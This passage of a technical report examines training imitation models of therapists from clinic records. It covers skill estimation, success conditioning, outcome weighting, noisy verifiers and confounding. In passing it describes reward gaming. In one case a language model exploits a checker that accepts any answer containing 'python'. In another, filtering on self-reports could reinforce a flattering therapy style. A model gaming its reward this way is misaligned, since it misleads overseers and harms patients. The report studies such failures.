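| Average error in estimated skill | below 0.004 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Share of "optimal" labels that were correct, before practice in the simulator | 99.9% to 100% | 43% to 79% |
| The same share after practice | 99.9% to 100% | 88% to 99.9% |
| LEOS-IL's score on a four-legged walking task | 6,085 | 5,932 |
| Behavior cloning's score on that task | 1,342 | 1,473 |

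In the narrow range, the algorithm still ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated the skill of all of them. On the walking task, it estimated the weakest demonstrator's skill at 0.148, when the true value was 0.05. Practice in the simulator mattered a great deal. Without relabeling during practice, the score fell from 5,932 to 3,316. But practice alone does not explain LEOS-IL's advantage, because GAIL, which also practices in the simulator but treats all demonstrators as equally good, scored about 1,400 in both tests.

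These tests favored LEOS-IL in two ways. The researchers built every dataset from exactly two policies, as the algorithm assumes. They also set the share of actions it treats as optimal during practice to the true share, which was 10 percent in the narrow range. When they set it to 20 percent, the score on the walking task fell to 1,757. A clinic would not know the true share, and its therapists would have to practice on real or simulated patients instead of in a physics engine.

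### Why good and bad can trade places

Step 5 is necessary because we cannot tell from the records alone which of the two policies is the good one. Replacing every skill α with 1 − α and every score x with 1 − x leaves αx + (1 − α)(1 − x) unchanged, so the algorithm would predict the demonstrators' identities equally well if it mistook the worst demonstrators for the best.

The method of Dawid and Skene has the same ambiguity, and statisticians usually remove it by assuming that most raters are competent. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes software that starts from a weak assumption that raters choose the right category about 60 percent of the time. That is reasonable for anesthetists rating a patient's fitness, but it is harder to justify for therapists responding to a skipped exercise, because the developer is trying to find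 out whether most of them respond well.

Pan and colleagues asked an expert five questions in their main tests and found that one worked about as well. One was enough because the labels, once any reversal was corrected, were at least 90 percent accurate on the task they used to compare numbers of questions. If the labels were only 60 percent accurate, one question would lead to the wrong decision about whether to reverse them 40 percent of the time, and the majority answer from five would do so 32 percent of the time. This assumes that the expert is always right, which is less safe to assume for replies to patients than for a robot's movements.

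### What to do with an estimate of skill

A developer can use estimated skill to filter the data, to weight it, or to condition the model on skill.

Filtering means copying only the demonstrators with the highest estimated skill. If the example clinic copied its ten highest-rated therapists, the expected gain over the clinic average would be about 0.39 standard deviations times the correlation between estimated and true skill. A correlation of 0.3 would give a gain of 0.12 standard deviations, and a correlation of −0.3 would put the clone 0.12 below the average. Filtering would also discard 90 percent of the transcripts. On the robot-arm task, cloning only the two good operators gave a success rate of 66 percent, compared with 78 percent for cloning all six, so the extra data helped more than excluding the weaker operators.

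Weighting keeps all the data but gives skilled demonstrators more influence, as VILD does when it learns its reward.

Conditioning means attaching a skill level to each record during training, then setting that level high when the model is used. Maia-2, the chess model described earlier, takes a player's rating as this input. A model of therapists could learn what they have in common from all the records, and how the highly rated ones differ from the labels. Tangkaratt and colleagues found that a policy conditioned on an unlabeled code could perform well when they chose the right code, but did poorly on average when they chose codes at random. So a model may have learned good behavior that nobody can use until they find the input that produces it.

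### What the methods would find among therapists

The papers on VILD, ILEED and LEOS-IL include no tests on conversations, so we can only infer from the methods' assumptions how well they would perform on therapy.

Suppose a clinic has 70 cognitive behavioral therapists and 30 psychodynamic ones, all equally skilled. LEOS-IL looks for two kinds of action that occur in different proportions in different people's records, and the two styles of therapy fit that description well. Its estimate of a therapist's skill would largely be the share of their replies that belong to one style. The estimates would be widely spread, so the check in step 4 would miss the problem, and a cognitive behavioral expert in step 5 would probably choose the cognitive behavioral replies. ILEED would tend to treat the larger school's style as optimal and the smaller school's as noise.

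The developer could label each transcript with its type of therapy and run the algorithm on each type separately. Each type would still contain smaller groups, such as therapists who trained under the same supervisor, and these groups may not have been recorded.

ILEED and VILD would also favor predictable therapists. They would rate a therapist who gives every patient the same scripted answer as highly skilled, because the answers have no random variation. Adapting to each patient's tone of voice would look like random variation, because the transcript doesn't record tone.

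These methods can recognize a minority that knows better, but only if its members agree with one another while everyone else makes scattered mistakes. If the majority shares a habit, the dissenters look unskilled. In the earlier calculation, therapists split 60 to 40 on each of 20 habits. A method that finds only one pattern of agreement would rate those therapists by how often they side with the majority.

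| Habits on which the majority is right | Correlation between siding with the majority and true skill | Result of copying the ten most conventional therapists |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 1.0 | +0.39 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.2 | +0.08 |
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 20 | −0.4 | −0.15 |

If the majority is right on 14 habits, taking a majority vote on each habit gives +0.33, more than twice the gain from finding and copying the most conventional therapists. Under these assumptions, estimating skill from how conventional therapists are doesn't improve on voting. It could help if some therapists were careless about all their habits, because their scattered errors would make them identifiable. But trained therapists probably differ less in carelessness than the simulated demonstrators did.

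### Adding a few labels

A small amount of outside information could prevent the worst of these errors. Pan and colleagues describe several methods that use such information. One uses experts' confidence scores for some of the demonstrations. Another learns from a few quality labels and is designed to recognize good demonstrations in different styles. Others ask people which of two demonstrations is better, and one of these collects an answer only when the difference is large. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) covers methods that train a reward model to fit a ranking of demonstrations from best to worst.

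The labels have to reflect skill. Seniority would be a poor label because experience hardly predicts therapists' results, and expert ratings of competence in cognitive behavioral therapy did not predict patients' outcomes. The test in which therapists respond to re-enacted difficult moments is more promising, since its scores were related to how fast clients improved. A clinic could give the test to 20 or 30 of its therapists and use their scores to train a model to recognize skilled replies in the other therapists' transcripts. With so few therapists tested, the model might instead learn some irrelevant trait that the high scorers happen to share.

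Recent work on teaching shows that quality labels can make weaker demonstrations useful. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (Islam, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) used records of 244 students working with a computer probability tutor. For most problems, the students chose whether to solve the problem alone, work through it with the tutor or read a worked example. The researchers classed 94 students as good demonstrators based on tests taken before and after the problems. They then trained models to predict the choices of students in a later semester.

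The HALIDE method divides each student's record into phases with different goals and gives more weight to students who learned more. An earlier version without weights predicted 72.4 percent of choices correctly when trained only on the 94 good demonstrators. Adding the other 150 students with equal weight lowered accuracy to 69.8 percent, while adding them with weights based on how much each student learned raised it to 77.6 percent. Weighting did not help a simpler method without phases. Adding the weaker students raised that method's accuracy from 67.3 to 70.5 percent with equal weights, but only to 69.7 percent with weights based on learning. The results varied considerably between semesters.

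HALIDE's weights come from test scores, so it is not an example of inferring skill without outcomes. Those scores arrive soon after the lesson and measure what the tutor teaches, which makes them much better labels than a therapy clinic could expect. Islam and colleagues warn that noisy or misleading rankings could reduce the method's benefit. They measured how well the model predicted students' choices, not whether following its advice would help anyone learn.

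Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, then spreads each record's quality rating over its individual decisions, instead of giving every decision the same weight. This outperformed HALIDE on three sets of hospital records and on student data. In a separate classroom experiment, students learned more when a policy trained on demonstrations occasionally overruled their choices than when they received no adaptive guidance. That policy was trained with an older method that lacks quality weights, so the experiment supports learning from demonstrations in general but does not test the weighting.

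A clinic that has outcomes can use them to check skill estimates made without them, even if the outcomes are too noisy to rank individual therapists. In the example clinic, if estimated skill had a correlation of 0.4 with true skill, its correlation with the therapists' average outcomes would be about 0.33, because those averages are partly chance. With 100 therapists, the clinic would have about a 92 percent chance of detecting this correlation at the usual significance level. If the correlation with true skill were 0.2, the chance of detection would fall to 37 percent, but the observed correlation would still have the right sign about 95 percent of the time, so the clinic could usually tell whether the ranking was reversed.

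## How much is gained by imitating the cases that went well?

Imitating only the successful cases works better than imitating all of them, but the gain is small when outcomes are mostly noise. In the example clinic, a model that copies the best quarter of cases does 0.06 standard deviations better than the average therapist. A model that uses the same scores to find the quarter of therapists with the best average outcomes, and copies them, does 0.23 standard deviations better.

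### Conditioning on success

The simplest way to use outcomes is to choose a success criterion, such as recovery, delete every case that fails it, and run behavior cloning on the rest. Russo (2026) calls this success conditioning in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Developers of language models usually call it rejection sampling, and others call it filtered behavior cloning.

In the earlier example of the skipped exercise, therapists reassured the patient 60 times in 100, explained 30 times and asked a question 10 times. If 40 percent of patients recover after reassurance or explanation, and 60 percent after the question, the 42 successful cases consist of 24 reassurances, 12 explanations and 6 questions. A model trained on those cases asks the question 14 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a model trained on all 100.

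Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here π₀ is the demonstrators' policy, and π₊ is the policy obtained by perfectly cloning the successful cases. Q(s, a) is the chance of success after action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average chance of success in that situation. An action is more common under π₊ than under π₀ if its success rate is above the average for that situation, and less common if it is below.

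The new policy raises the recovery rate in the example from 42 percent to 42.9 percent, while a model that always asked would reach 60 percent. The gain is small because the formula multiplies each probability by Q/V, and Q cannot exceed 1. If 45 percent of all cases succeed, no action can become more than 2.2 times as common. Even if a reply always led to recovery, its share would rise from 2 percent of cases to at most 4.4 percent.

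### Why the gain equals the action-influence

For a single decision, the new success rate is the average of Q² divided by V. Subtracting the old rate, V, leaves a gain of

Var(Q) / V

where Var(Q) is the variance of the success rate across the actions that demonstrators take. Dividing by V once more gives the relative gain, Var(Q)/V². This is the action-influence, the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the success rates to their mean.

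Russo proved that the relative gain also equals the size of the change in policy, if we measure that size by the chi-squared divergence:

Σₐ π₀(a | s) · [π₊(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1]²

In the example with the skipped exercise, all three quantities equal 0.020. In longer tasks, the equality holds in each situation if we measure the expected benefit of changing one action and then continuing as the demonstrators did. If the model instead follows the new policy to the end, the relative improvement is at least as large as the action-influence.

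Russo's example has two options, which succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and a demonstrator who picks between them at random. After success conditioning, the model picks the better option 50.5 percent of the time. This raises the success rate from the demonstrator's 50 percent to 50.005 percent. Always picking the better option would raise it to 50.5 percent, so success conditioning achieves 1 percent of the possible improvement.

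By the theorem, exact success conditioning can't lower the success rate. If actions have little effect on success, it also changes the policy very little. Russo therefore suggests comparing the old and new policies to check how much was gained, which requires no new outcome data.

With limited data, this check can be too optimistic. Suppose 45 percent of patients in the example clinic recover, and the action is the choice of which therapist to imitate. The true action-influence is about 0.04, which means a gain of 1.7 percentage points. But each therapist's recovery rate is estimated from only 40 patients, so chance makes the estimated rates differ more than the true ones. The measured change in policy would be about 0.07, suggesting a gain of 3.1 points. Russo's theory describes exact conditioning and mostly does not address these effects of limited data.

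### Weighting cases instead of deleting them

A developer can keep every case and give more weight to those with better outcomes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) groups filtering and weighting with conditioning on a desired level of performance.

Suppose each outcome y lies between 0 and 1. The developer could filter the cases at random, keeping each with probability y, and imitate those that remain. Or the developer could keep every case and weight its log-probability by y. With enough data, both procedures lead to the same policy, which is proportional to π₀(a | s) times the average outcome after action a in state s. Weighting avoids the randomness of choosing which cases to keep. If the only outcomes are recovered and not recovered, the weights are 1 and 0, and weighting is the same as filtering.

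Russo's results therefore also apply to graded outcomes. Brun and Sun (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that the update is the same as in reward-weighted regression, an established reinforcement learning method.

The gain from weighting by outcome depends heavily on where the scale's zero is. If the example clinic sets 0 at three standard deviations below the mean and 1 at three above, the gain is only 0.017 standard deviations, because an average case still gets half the maximum weight. An exponential weight, exp(βy), favors good outcomes more strongly. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, derive weights of this form as the best way to raise the expected reward while staying close to the recorded behavior. In the example clinic, with y measured in standard deviations, exponential weights gain 0.05 × β. With β =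 1, a case one standard deviation better counts 2.7 times as much, and the gain is 0.05.

### What published recovery rates imply

The three groups of therapists in the English service studied by Saxon and colleagues give a rough idea of the gain in practice. A clone with a full memory in effect picks a therapist to imitate for each new patient, so we can treat the choice of group as the action. Filtering for the cases that went well changes the probability of choosing each group.

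| Therapists | Recovery rate | Share of all cases | Share of recovered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | 25.6% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| Average | 46.4% | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| Above average | 63.7% | 13.2% | 18.3% |

Cloning all the cases would give an expected recovery rate of 45.9 percent. Cloning only the recovered cases would raise it to 48.0 percent, a gain of 2.1 points. Cloning only the above-average therapists would give 63.7 percent. Filtering by outcome helps little here because almost three-quarters of the recovered patients had average therapists, and some had poor ones.

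The published rates exaggerate the differences between the groups. With the rough corrected rates estimated earlier, 59 percent for the best group and 32 percent for the worst, the gain falls to 1.1 points. But putting 43 therapists in a single middle group hides differences among them that filtering could use. The calculation for the example clinic, which considers each of the 100 therapists separately, gives a gain of 1.7 points.

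Errors in the outcome labels reduce the gain. If a random fifth of the labels in the table were switched between recovered and failed, the gain would fall from 2.1 to 1.2 points. If a random half were switched, the gain would be zero.

Recording failures as recoveries does more harm than missing recoveries. If the clinic missed a fifth of the recoveries at random, it would have less data, but the gain would stay at 2.1 points because the remaining recovered cases would have the same mix of therapists. If it wrongly recorded a fifth of the failures as recoveries, the gain would fall to 1.4 points. A developer who can't avoid errors should therefore prefer a test that misses some successes to one that counts some failures as successes. This assumes that the misses are random, which may not be true of patients who never return the final questionnaire.

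### Choosing cases or choosing therapists

In the example clinic, a developer could keep a quarter of the transcripts by selecting either the 1,000 cases with the best outcomes or all the cases of the 25 therapists with the best average outcomes. The table shows the gain over the clinic average from each choice, in standard deviations of outcome.

| What the model copies | Gain if ρ = 0.05 | Gain if ρ = 0.01 |
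|---|---|---|
| Best quarter of cases | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Best quarter of therapists by average outcome | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Truly best quarter of therapists | 0.28 | 0.13 |

On the PHQ-9, assuming 6 points per standard deviation, the gains at ρ = 0.05 are about 0.4, 1.4 and 1.7 points.

The best quarter of cases have outcomes averaging 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, assuming a normal distribution. Only 5 percent of that advantage, or 0.06 standard deviations, comes from the therapist. The rest comes from luck and easier patients. Selecting the best quarter of therapists by their average outcome over 40 patients removes most of the luck. Their true skill is then 1.27 × 0.22 × √0.68, or 0.23 standard deviations above the mean, where 0.22 is the standard deviation of therapist skill and 0.68 is the reliability of the averages.

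A clinic that knows which therapist treated each patient should therefore use that information. Success conditioning applied to separate cases ignores it.

But this comparison leaves out that filtering by case can use differences in how the same therapist treats different patients, which averaging by therapist hides. A therapist may ask one patient about a skipped exercise and reassure another. If asking helps, the cases where the therapist asked will pass the filter more often.

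The example clinic assumes that a therapist is equally skilled with every patient, so it leaves out the effect of choices that vary within a therapist's own work. Let κ be the share of outcome variance that comes from these choices. If their benefits add up, copying the best quarter of cases gains 1.27 × (ρ + κ). With κ = 0.05, the gain doubles to 0.13. Filtering cases would match filtering therapists only if κ were about 0.13, more than twice the therapist effect. There seems to be no direct estimate of κ. It might well be larger than ρ, since a therapist makes hundreds of choices in each treatment, but many of those choices may have little effect or cancel out.

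A developer could also combine the methods by selecting therapists first and then giving more weight to their better cases.

Successful transcripts also contain more patients who responded well to whatever the therapist did, and fewer moments when a patient was getting worse. Russo distinguishes the situations that occur in successful records from those the new policy will meet. These are the same when the results of an action are certain, as when a language model adds a word to its own text, but they differ in therapy because a patient may answer the same question in many ways. A clone trained only on successful transcripts would be trained on fewer examples of deteriorating patients, whom a new therapist most needs to know how to help.

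### When success is luck

A developer can train on all the cases, including the poor ones, and tell the model how each one ended. When using the model, the developer then asks for a good outcome. Kumar and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2019, and the Decision Transformer made the idea popular in 2021. The idea is appealing because every record becomes a correct example of how to get a particular result, even if the treatment and the result were mediocre.

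The Decision Transformer's added complexity may not be necessary. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compared it with deleting the poor records and cloning the rest. Filtering did as well or better on simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards.

Conditioning an imitation policy on a good outcome can lead to very poor choices when outcomes depend on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three options, which the demonstrators choose equally often. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles, one of which pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5.

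Suppose we ask the model for a return of 1. Among the records with that return, two-thirds used the safe option and one-third used the gamble. The model imitates this mix and earns an average of −0.17 (⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5), when it could have earned 1 every time by choosing the safe option. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

This doesn't contradict Russo's guarantee. If success means a return of exactly 1, the success rate rises from 50 to 83 percent. But this definition treats a small loss and a ruinous one alike. A clinic that filters on recovery has the same problem. Suppose a confrontational technique leads to recovery in 55 percent of patients and makes 20 percent seriously worse, while a gentler one leads to recovery in 50 percent and harms nobody. Filtering would favor the confrontational technique.

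*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a more extreme case, in which one action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1 percent and another always gives 10. A model asked for the highest recorded return takes the first action, whose average reward is only 1. The paper proposes conditioning only on what the actions control. Its method learns a summary of each record's future that must contain no information about chance events beyond what can be predicted from the earlier history and the action. A second model estimates the average return for each summary. To act, the program samples many summaries, picks the one with the highest estimated average, and chooses an action based on it.

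Paster and colleagues use a similar remedy called ESPER. It groups records by behavior so that knowing a record's group does not help predict chance events, then labels each record with its group's average return. The model learns to act like the groups with high averages. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER scored 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.80 for conditioning on each record's own return. In the puzzle game 2048, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57.

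Replacing each patient's outcome with the therapist's average is a simple version of this remedy, which is why selecting therapists gains more than selecting cases in the example clinic. A better grouping might combine therapists who behave alike, or separate the two kinds of therapy that one therapist delivers. But Yang and colleagues point out that two very different kinds of behavior may have the same average, and that a model that conditions on the average alone will blend them.

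Chance also limits what conditioning on outcomes can achieve in theory. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that this method finds the best policy only if the records include expert behavior, each return corresponds to one best action, and the results of actions are nearly certain, which is far from true in therapy.

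### How high to set the bar

A stricter definition of success usually makes filtering more powerful. The action-influence measures the spread of success rates relative to their mean, and a stricter definition lowers the mean. In the example clinic, copying the best 45 percent of cases gains 0.04 standard deviations of outcome, the best quarter 0.06, the best tenth 0.09 and the best hundredth 0.13. However, the best hundredth would leave only 40 transcripts to learn from.

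A strict bar can also select the wrong behavior. Russo proved that, in any one situation, replacing the true objective with a different success criterion multiplies the expected gain by

√(new action-influence / old action-influence) × correlation

The correlation is between actions' advantages under the true objective and their advantages under the new criterion. A stricter bar helps as long as the rise in action-influence outweighs the fall in the correlation. If the correlation turns negative, filtering makes the policy worse.

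He illustrates this with 100 options that pay between 0 and 1. One special option almost always pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but each payment tends to be close to either 0 or 1. The demonstrators choose all the options equally often, so the special one starts with 1 percent of the choices. The results below are for ordinary options with a typical spread (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5).

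| Payment needed for success | Chance with the special option | Chance with an ordinary option | Special option's share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bar, weighting by payment | – | – | 1.8% |
| Above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 58% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

At the strictest bar, the model learns to avoid the best option, because the ordinary options are more likely to produce an exceptional result.

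The same could happen with therapists. Suppose the first therapist's patients average 0.3 standard deviations above the clinic mean with a spread of 0.9, and the second's average 0 with a spread of 1.2. If success means an outcome in the top quarter, 34 percent of the first therapist's patients succeed and 29 percent of the second's. If it means the top 1 percent, the figures are 1.2 and 2.6 percent, so the worse therapist supplies more than twice as many successes from the same number of patients. The order reverses when the threshold passes 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, a level about one patient in nine exceeds. A moderate threshold is therefore safer, unless the clinic has checked that its therapists' outcomes are about equally spread.

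Even when all therapists have the same spread, the shape of the noise matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied selection on a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error's tail falls off fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected cases grows without limit as the selection threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value eventually falls back to the ordinary average, because the highest scores are almost all due to large errors.

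A PHQ-9 score can fall by at most 27 points, which limits the size of any error, but a few large errors are still enough to spoil a strict filter. Suppose 1 percent of the example clinic's records have a data-entry mistake that makes the outcome look better than any real one. Copying the best quarter of cases would still gain about 0.06, since mistakes would make up only 4 percent of the selected cases. Copying the best 1 percent would gain nothing, because every selected case would be a mistake. Kwa and colleagues warn that their favorable result also depends on the errors being independent of true value, which seems untrue in practice.

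### Filtering again and again

One round of filtering changes the policy only a little, but a developer can repeat it by having the model trained on the first successes handle new cases, keeping the new successes, and continuing training on those. Filtering the same archive a second time removes nothing, because every remaining case is already a success.

Brun and Sun proved that repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original demonstrators sometimes took. For a single decision, they give the success rate after k rounds:

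Vₖ = Σₐ π₀(a) · Q(a)ᵏ⁺¹ / Σₐ π₀(a) · Q(a)ᵏ

With the English recovery rates, and again treating the choice of therapist group as the action, the results are:

| Rounds of filtering | Expected recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% |
| 1 | 48.0% |
| 2 | 49.8% |
| 5 | 54.3% |
| 10 | 60.4% |
| 20 | 63.5% |

If each round needed a new group of patients and a six-month wait, ten rounds would take at least five years. A developer with good estimates of each action's success rate could skip these rounds and choose the best action immediately.

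A computer can check an answer to a mathematics or programming problem in seconds, which makes it easy to run many rounds of imitation. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares a method called RAFT with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms that also learn from wrong answers. In the RAFT tests, the model writes four answers to each problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest before the next batch. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

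| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT with corrections for reused data | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

So learning from successes alone achieved most of the improvement. It also improved faster than GRPO at first, but the model's answers soon became less varied. This left fewer new answers to discover, and GRPO overtook it.

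Repeated filtering is closely related to policy gradient methods, which adjust a model's parameters in the direction that most increases expected reward. Russo showed that the first training step on a model's own successes is in exactly that direction. If the developer collects new cases after every step, repeated filtering is the same as REINFORCE, a classic policy gradient algorithm, apart from the size of the steps. If the developer takes many steps on the same successes, the model instead moves toward the filtered version of the model that produced them. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO, when answers are either right or wrong, is close to repeated filtering that also uses the wrong answers, with negative weight.

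Fresh cases matter because old successes become a poorer guide as the model changes. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Qin and Springenberg's finding that ordinary fine-tuning maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. The bound loosens as the model moves away from the policy that produced the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that training without failures is stable but keeps the model near its data, which limits progress until the model generates new samples. A therapy developer with only one archive faces this limit from the start.

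### Learning from wrong success labels

Research on language models also shows how much error in the success labels repeated training can tolerate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO with a checker that makes random mistakes. The key quantity is

J = (share of good answers the checker accepts) − (share of bad answers it accepts)

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. In the mathematical model, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect checker, but more slowly. If J is negative, the model being trained gets steadily worse. The programming experiments showed the predicted switch from improvement to decline at J = 0.

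Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short programs while reversing some of the test results. When they reversed all the results for a problem together, performance fell by less than 1 percentage point at a reversal rate of 20 percent, by about 2 points at 30 percent, and substantially at 40 percent. Reversing results separately for each answer to a problem did more damage, and a rate of 10 percent lowered the best score by about 4 points. The confidence intervals were wide enough to allow somewhat larger losses.

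*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reached a much less optimistic conclusion. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier noisy dataset were right. After they removed these, a model trained only on wrong answer keys scored 8 to 10 percent lower on mathematics than one trained on correct keys. Real human errors in a database-query dataset lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percent. Several algorithms meant to reduce the effect of noise did no better than plain GRPO.

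The kind of error explains much of the disagreement. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited. Wrong answer keys that match the model's own mistakes do more harm, because they reward the model for repeating those mistakes. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do the most harm. In one experiment, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent.

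Therapy outcomes are a weak signal even by the standards of these experiments. If we treat recovery as a test of whether a therapist is good, the example clinic's recovery rates of 54 percent for therapists one standard deviation above average and 36 percent for those one below give a J of 0.18. Reversing 40 percent of a perfect checker's results gives a J of 0.2, about the level at which Plesner's models began to do much worse. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the noise in therapy outcomes is near the limit of what these methods can tolerate.

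Slower learning is also a bigger problem for a clinic than for a developer with a fast checker. The developer can make up for random errors by running more rounds, but a clinic with a single archive has only one round and can't make up for them this way.

A model may also be able to exploit some errors in therapy outcome measures. The PHQ-9 is a self-report questionnaire, and a patient who likes her therapist may report feeling better than she does. If a warm, flattering style produced such reports without producing recovery, filtering would make that style more common, and each further round would strengthen it. Data from more patients would reduce random noise but not this bias. To detect the bias, a clinic would need a second measure that the style can't influence in the same way, such as an interview by someone who doesn't know which therapist the patient saw.

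## What do learned values and rewards add to imitation?

One therapist's patient has severe, long-standing depression and improves by 7 points on a symptom scale, while similar patients usually improve by 4. Another therapist's patient has milder, more recent depression and improves by 8 points, while similar patients usually improve by 9. The first therapist's replies are probably the better ones to copy, even though the second patient improved more, because the first patient improved by 3 points more than usual and the second by 1 point less.

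A model that learns what outcomes to expect can make this correction. Learned values can also combine the good parts of different cases, and a learned reward can produce behavior better than any demonstrator's. These gains depend on estimates that contain errors, and those errors matter more the more strongly a policy optimizes the estimates.

### The same correction under two names

In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is the difference between its expected result, Q(s, a), and the average expected result in the same situation, V(s):

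A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

One patient's outcome minus V(s) is a noisy estimate of it. Engineers call V(s) the baseline.

Psychotherapy researchers make the same correction when they adjust for case mix. They predict each patient's outcome from what the clinic knew at intake, as Saxon and colleagues did, and credit the therapist with the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. In education research, Islam makes a similar correction by dividing a student's gain from pretest to posttest by √(1 − pretest), so a gain of 0.10 counts as 0.20 for a student who started at 0.75 and as 0.11 for one who started at 0.19.

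Subtracting each patient's expected improvement can reverse a ranking of therapists. Suppose therapist A treats 30 severe patients and 10 mild ones, and therapist B treats 10 severe and 30 mild. Severe patients usually improve by 4 points and mild ones by 9. Each of A's patients improves by 1 point more than usual, and each of B's by 1 point less. The raw averages are 6.25 points for A and 6.75 for B, so the worse therapist looks better. After the subtraction, A averages +1 and B averages −1.

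If a developer estimated the expected figures from these 80 patients alone, though, severe patients would average 4.5 points and mild ones 8.5, because the better therapist treated most of the severe patients. The estimated gap between the therapists would then shrink from 2 points to 1.5. A multilevel model avoids this by estimating the effects of severity and of therapists together.

In the example clinic, patients come to therapists at random, so adjusting outcomes for intake information removes noise rather than bias. If that information explained 30 percent of the variance in outcomes, adjusting for it would raise the reliability of a therapist's average over 40 patients from 0.68 to 0.75. Copying the best quarter of therapists would then gain 0.25 standard deviations instead of 0.23, and copying the best quarter of cases would gain 0.08 instead of 0.06.

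### What unrecorded severity does

Both versions of the correction fail if the clinic did not record something that affects both the therapist's choice and the patient's improvement. Suppose half of the patients with a certain intake score have been depressed for many years, but the records don't show which half. These chronic patients improve by 4 points on average and the others by 8, whatever the therapist does. Therapists notice the difference in conversation. They gently support 80 percent of the chronic patients and challenge the rest, while they challenge 80 percent of the other patients and gently support the rest.

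Supported patients then improve by 4.8 points on average and challenged patients by 7.2. Challenging therefore appears to add 1.2 points to the baseline of 6, although it has no effect. Even if support added 2 points to every patient's improvement, supported patients would average 6.8, and support would still look worse than challenging. More data would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

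Researchers call this hidden confounding, and it biases estimates of how well an action works more than comparisons between therapists. If office staff assign patients by availability, each therapist gets a similar mix of chronic patients, whether or not the records show who is chronic, so comparisons between therapists are fair. But therapists choose what to say after meeting the patient, so random assignment doesn't remove the bias from an estimate of how well a particular reply works. Filtering by case has the same weakness.

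A value model that takes the conversation as input can recover some of what the intake form omits, because patients who have been ill for years often mention it. The input must include only what came before the reply the model is evaluating. Otherwise, the model's baseline would include some of the reply's effect.

A developer could also compare patients of therapists who challenge often with patients of therapists who seldom do. If patients were assigned to therapists at random, the two groups are similar at intake, so a difference in their outcomes is better evidence than a difference between patients who were challenged and patients who were supported. This comparison is less precise, because differences in skill between therapists add noise. Therapists who challenge often may also do other things differently.

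### Advantage-weighted imitation

The simplest way to use advantages is to keep cloning but give each recorded action a weight. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, describe a method with two steps. First, a program trains a model to predict results from situations. Then it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, each with the weight

exp(A / β)

Like the exponential weights on raw outcomes described earlier, these weights give the highest expected result for a limited move away from the recorded behavior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting policy multiplies each action's recorded probability by exp(A/β) and rescales the products to sum to 1. Here β divides the advantage, whereas in the earlier formula it multiplied the outcome, and it sets the penalty for moving away from the data. A large β gives almost ordinary cloning,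 and a small β concentrates the policy on the actions with the highest advantage.

Subtracting the baseline multiplies every weight within a situation by the same factor, so it changes only the relative weights of cases from different situations. With β = 3, weighting by raw improvement would give the mild patient's case at the start of this section 1.4 times the weight of the severe patient's. Weighting by advantage instead gives the severe patient's case 3.8 times the weight of the mild one's. Peng and colleagues found in their experiments that the baseline was crucial.

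It also matters whether the program averages results before or after computing the weights. In the earlier example of the skipped exercise, therapists asked the question 10 percent of the time, and the recovery rate was 60 percent after the question and 40 percent after other replies. The table shows how often a trained model would ask it.

| β | Weights from each reply's average result | Weights from each patient's own result |
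|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 14% |
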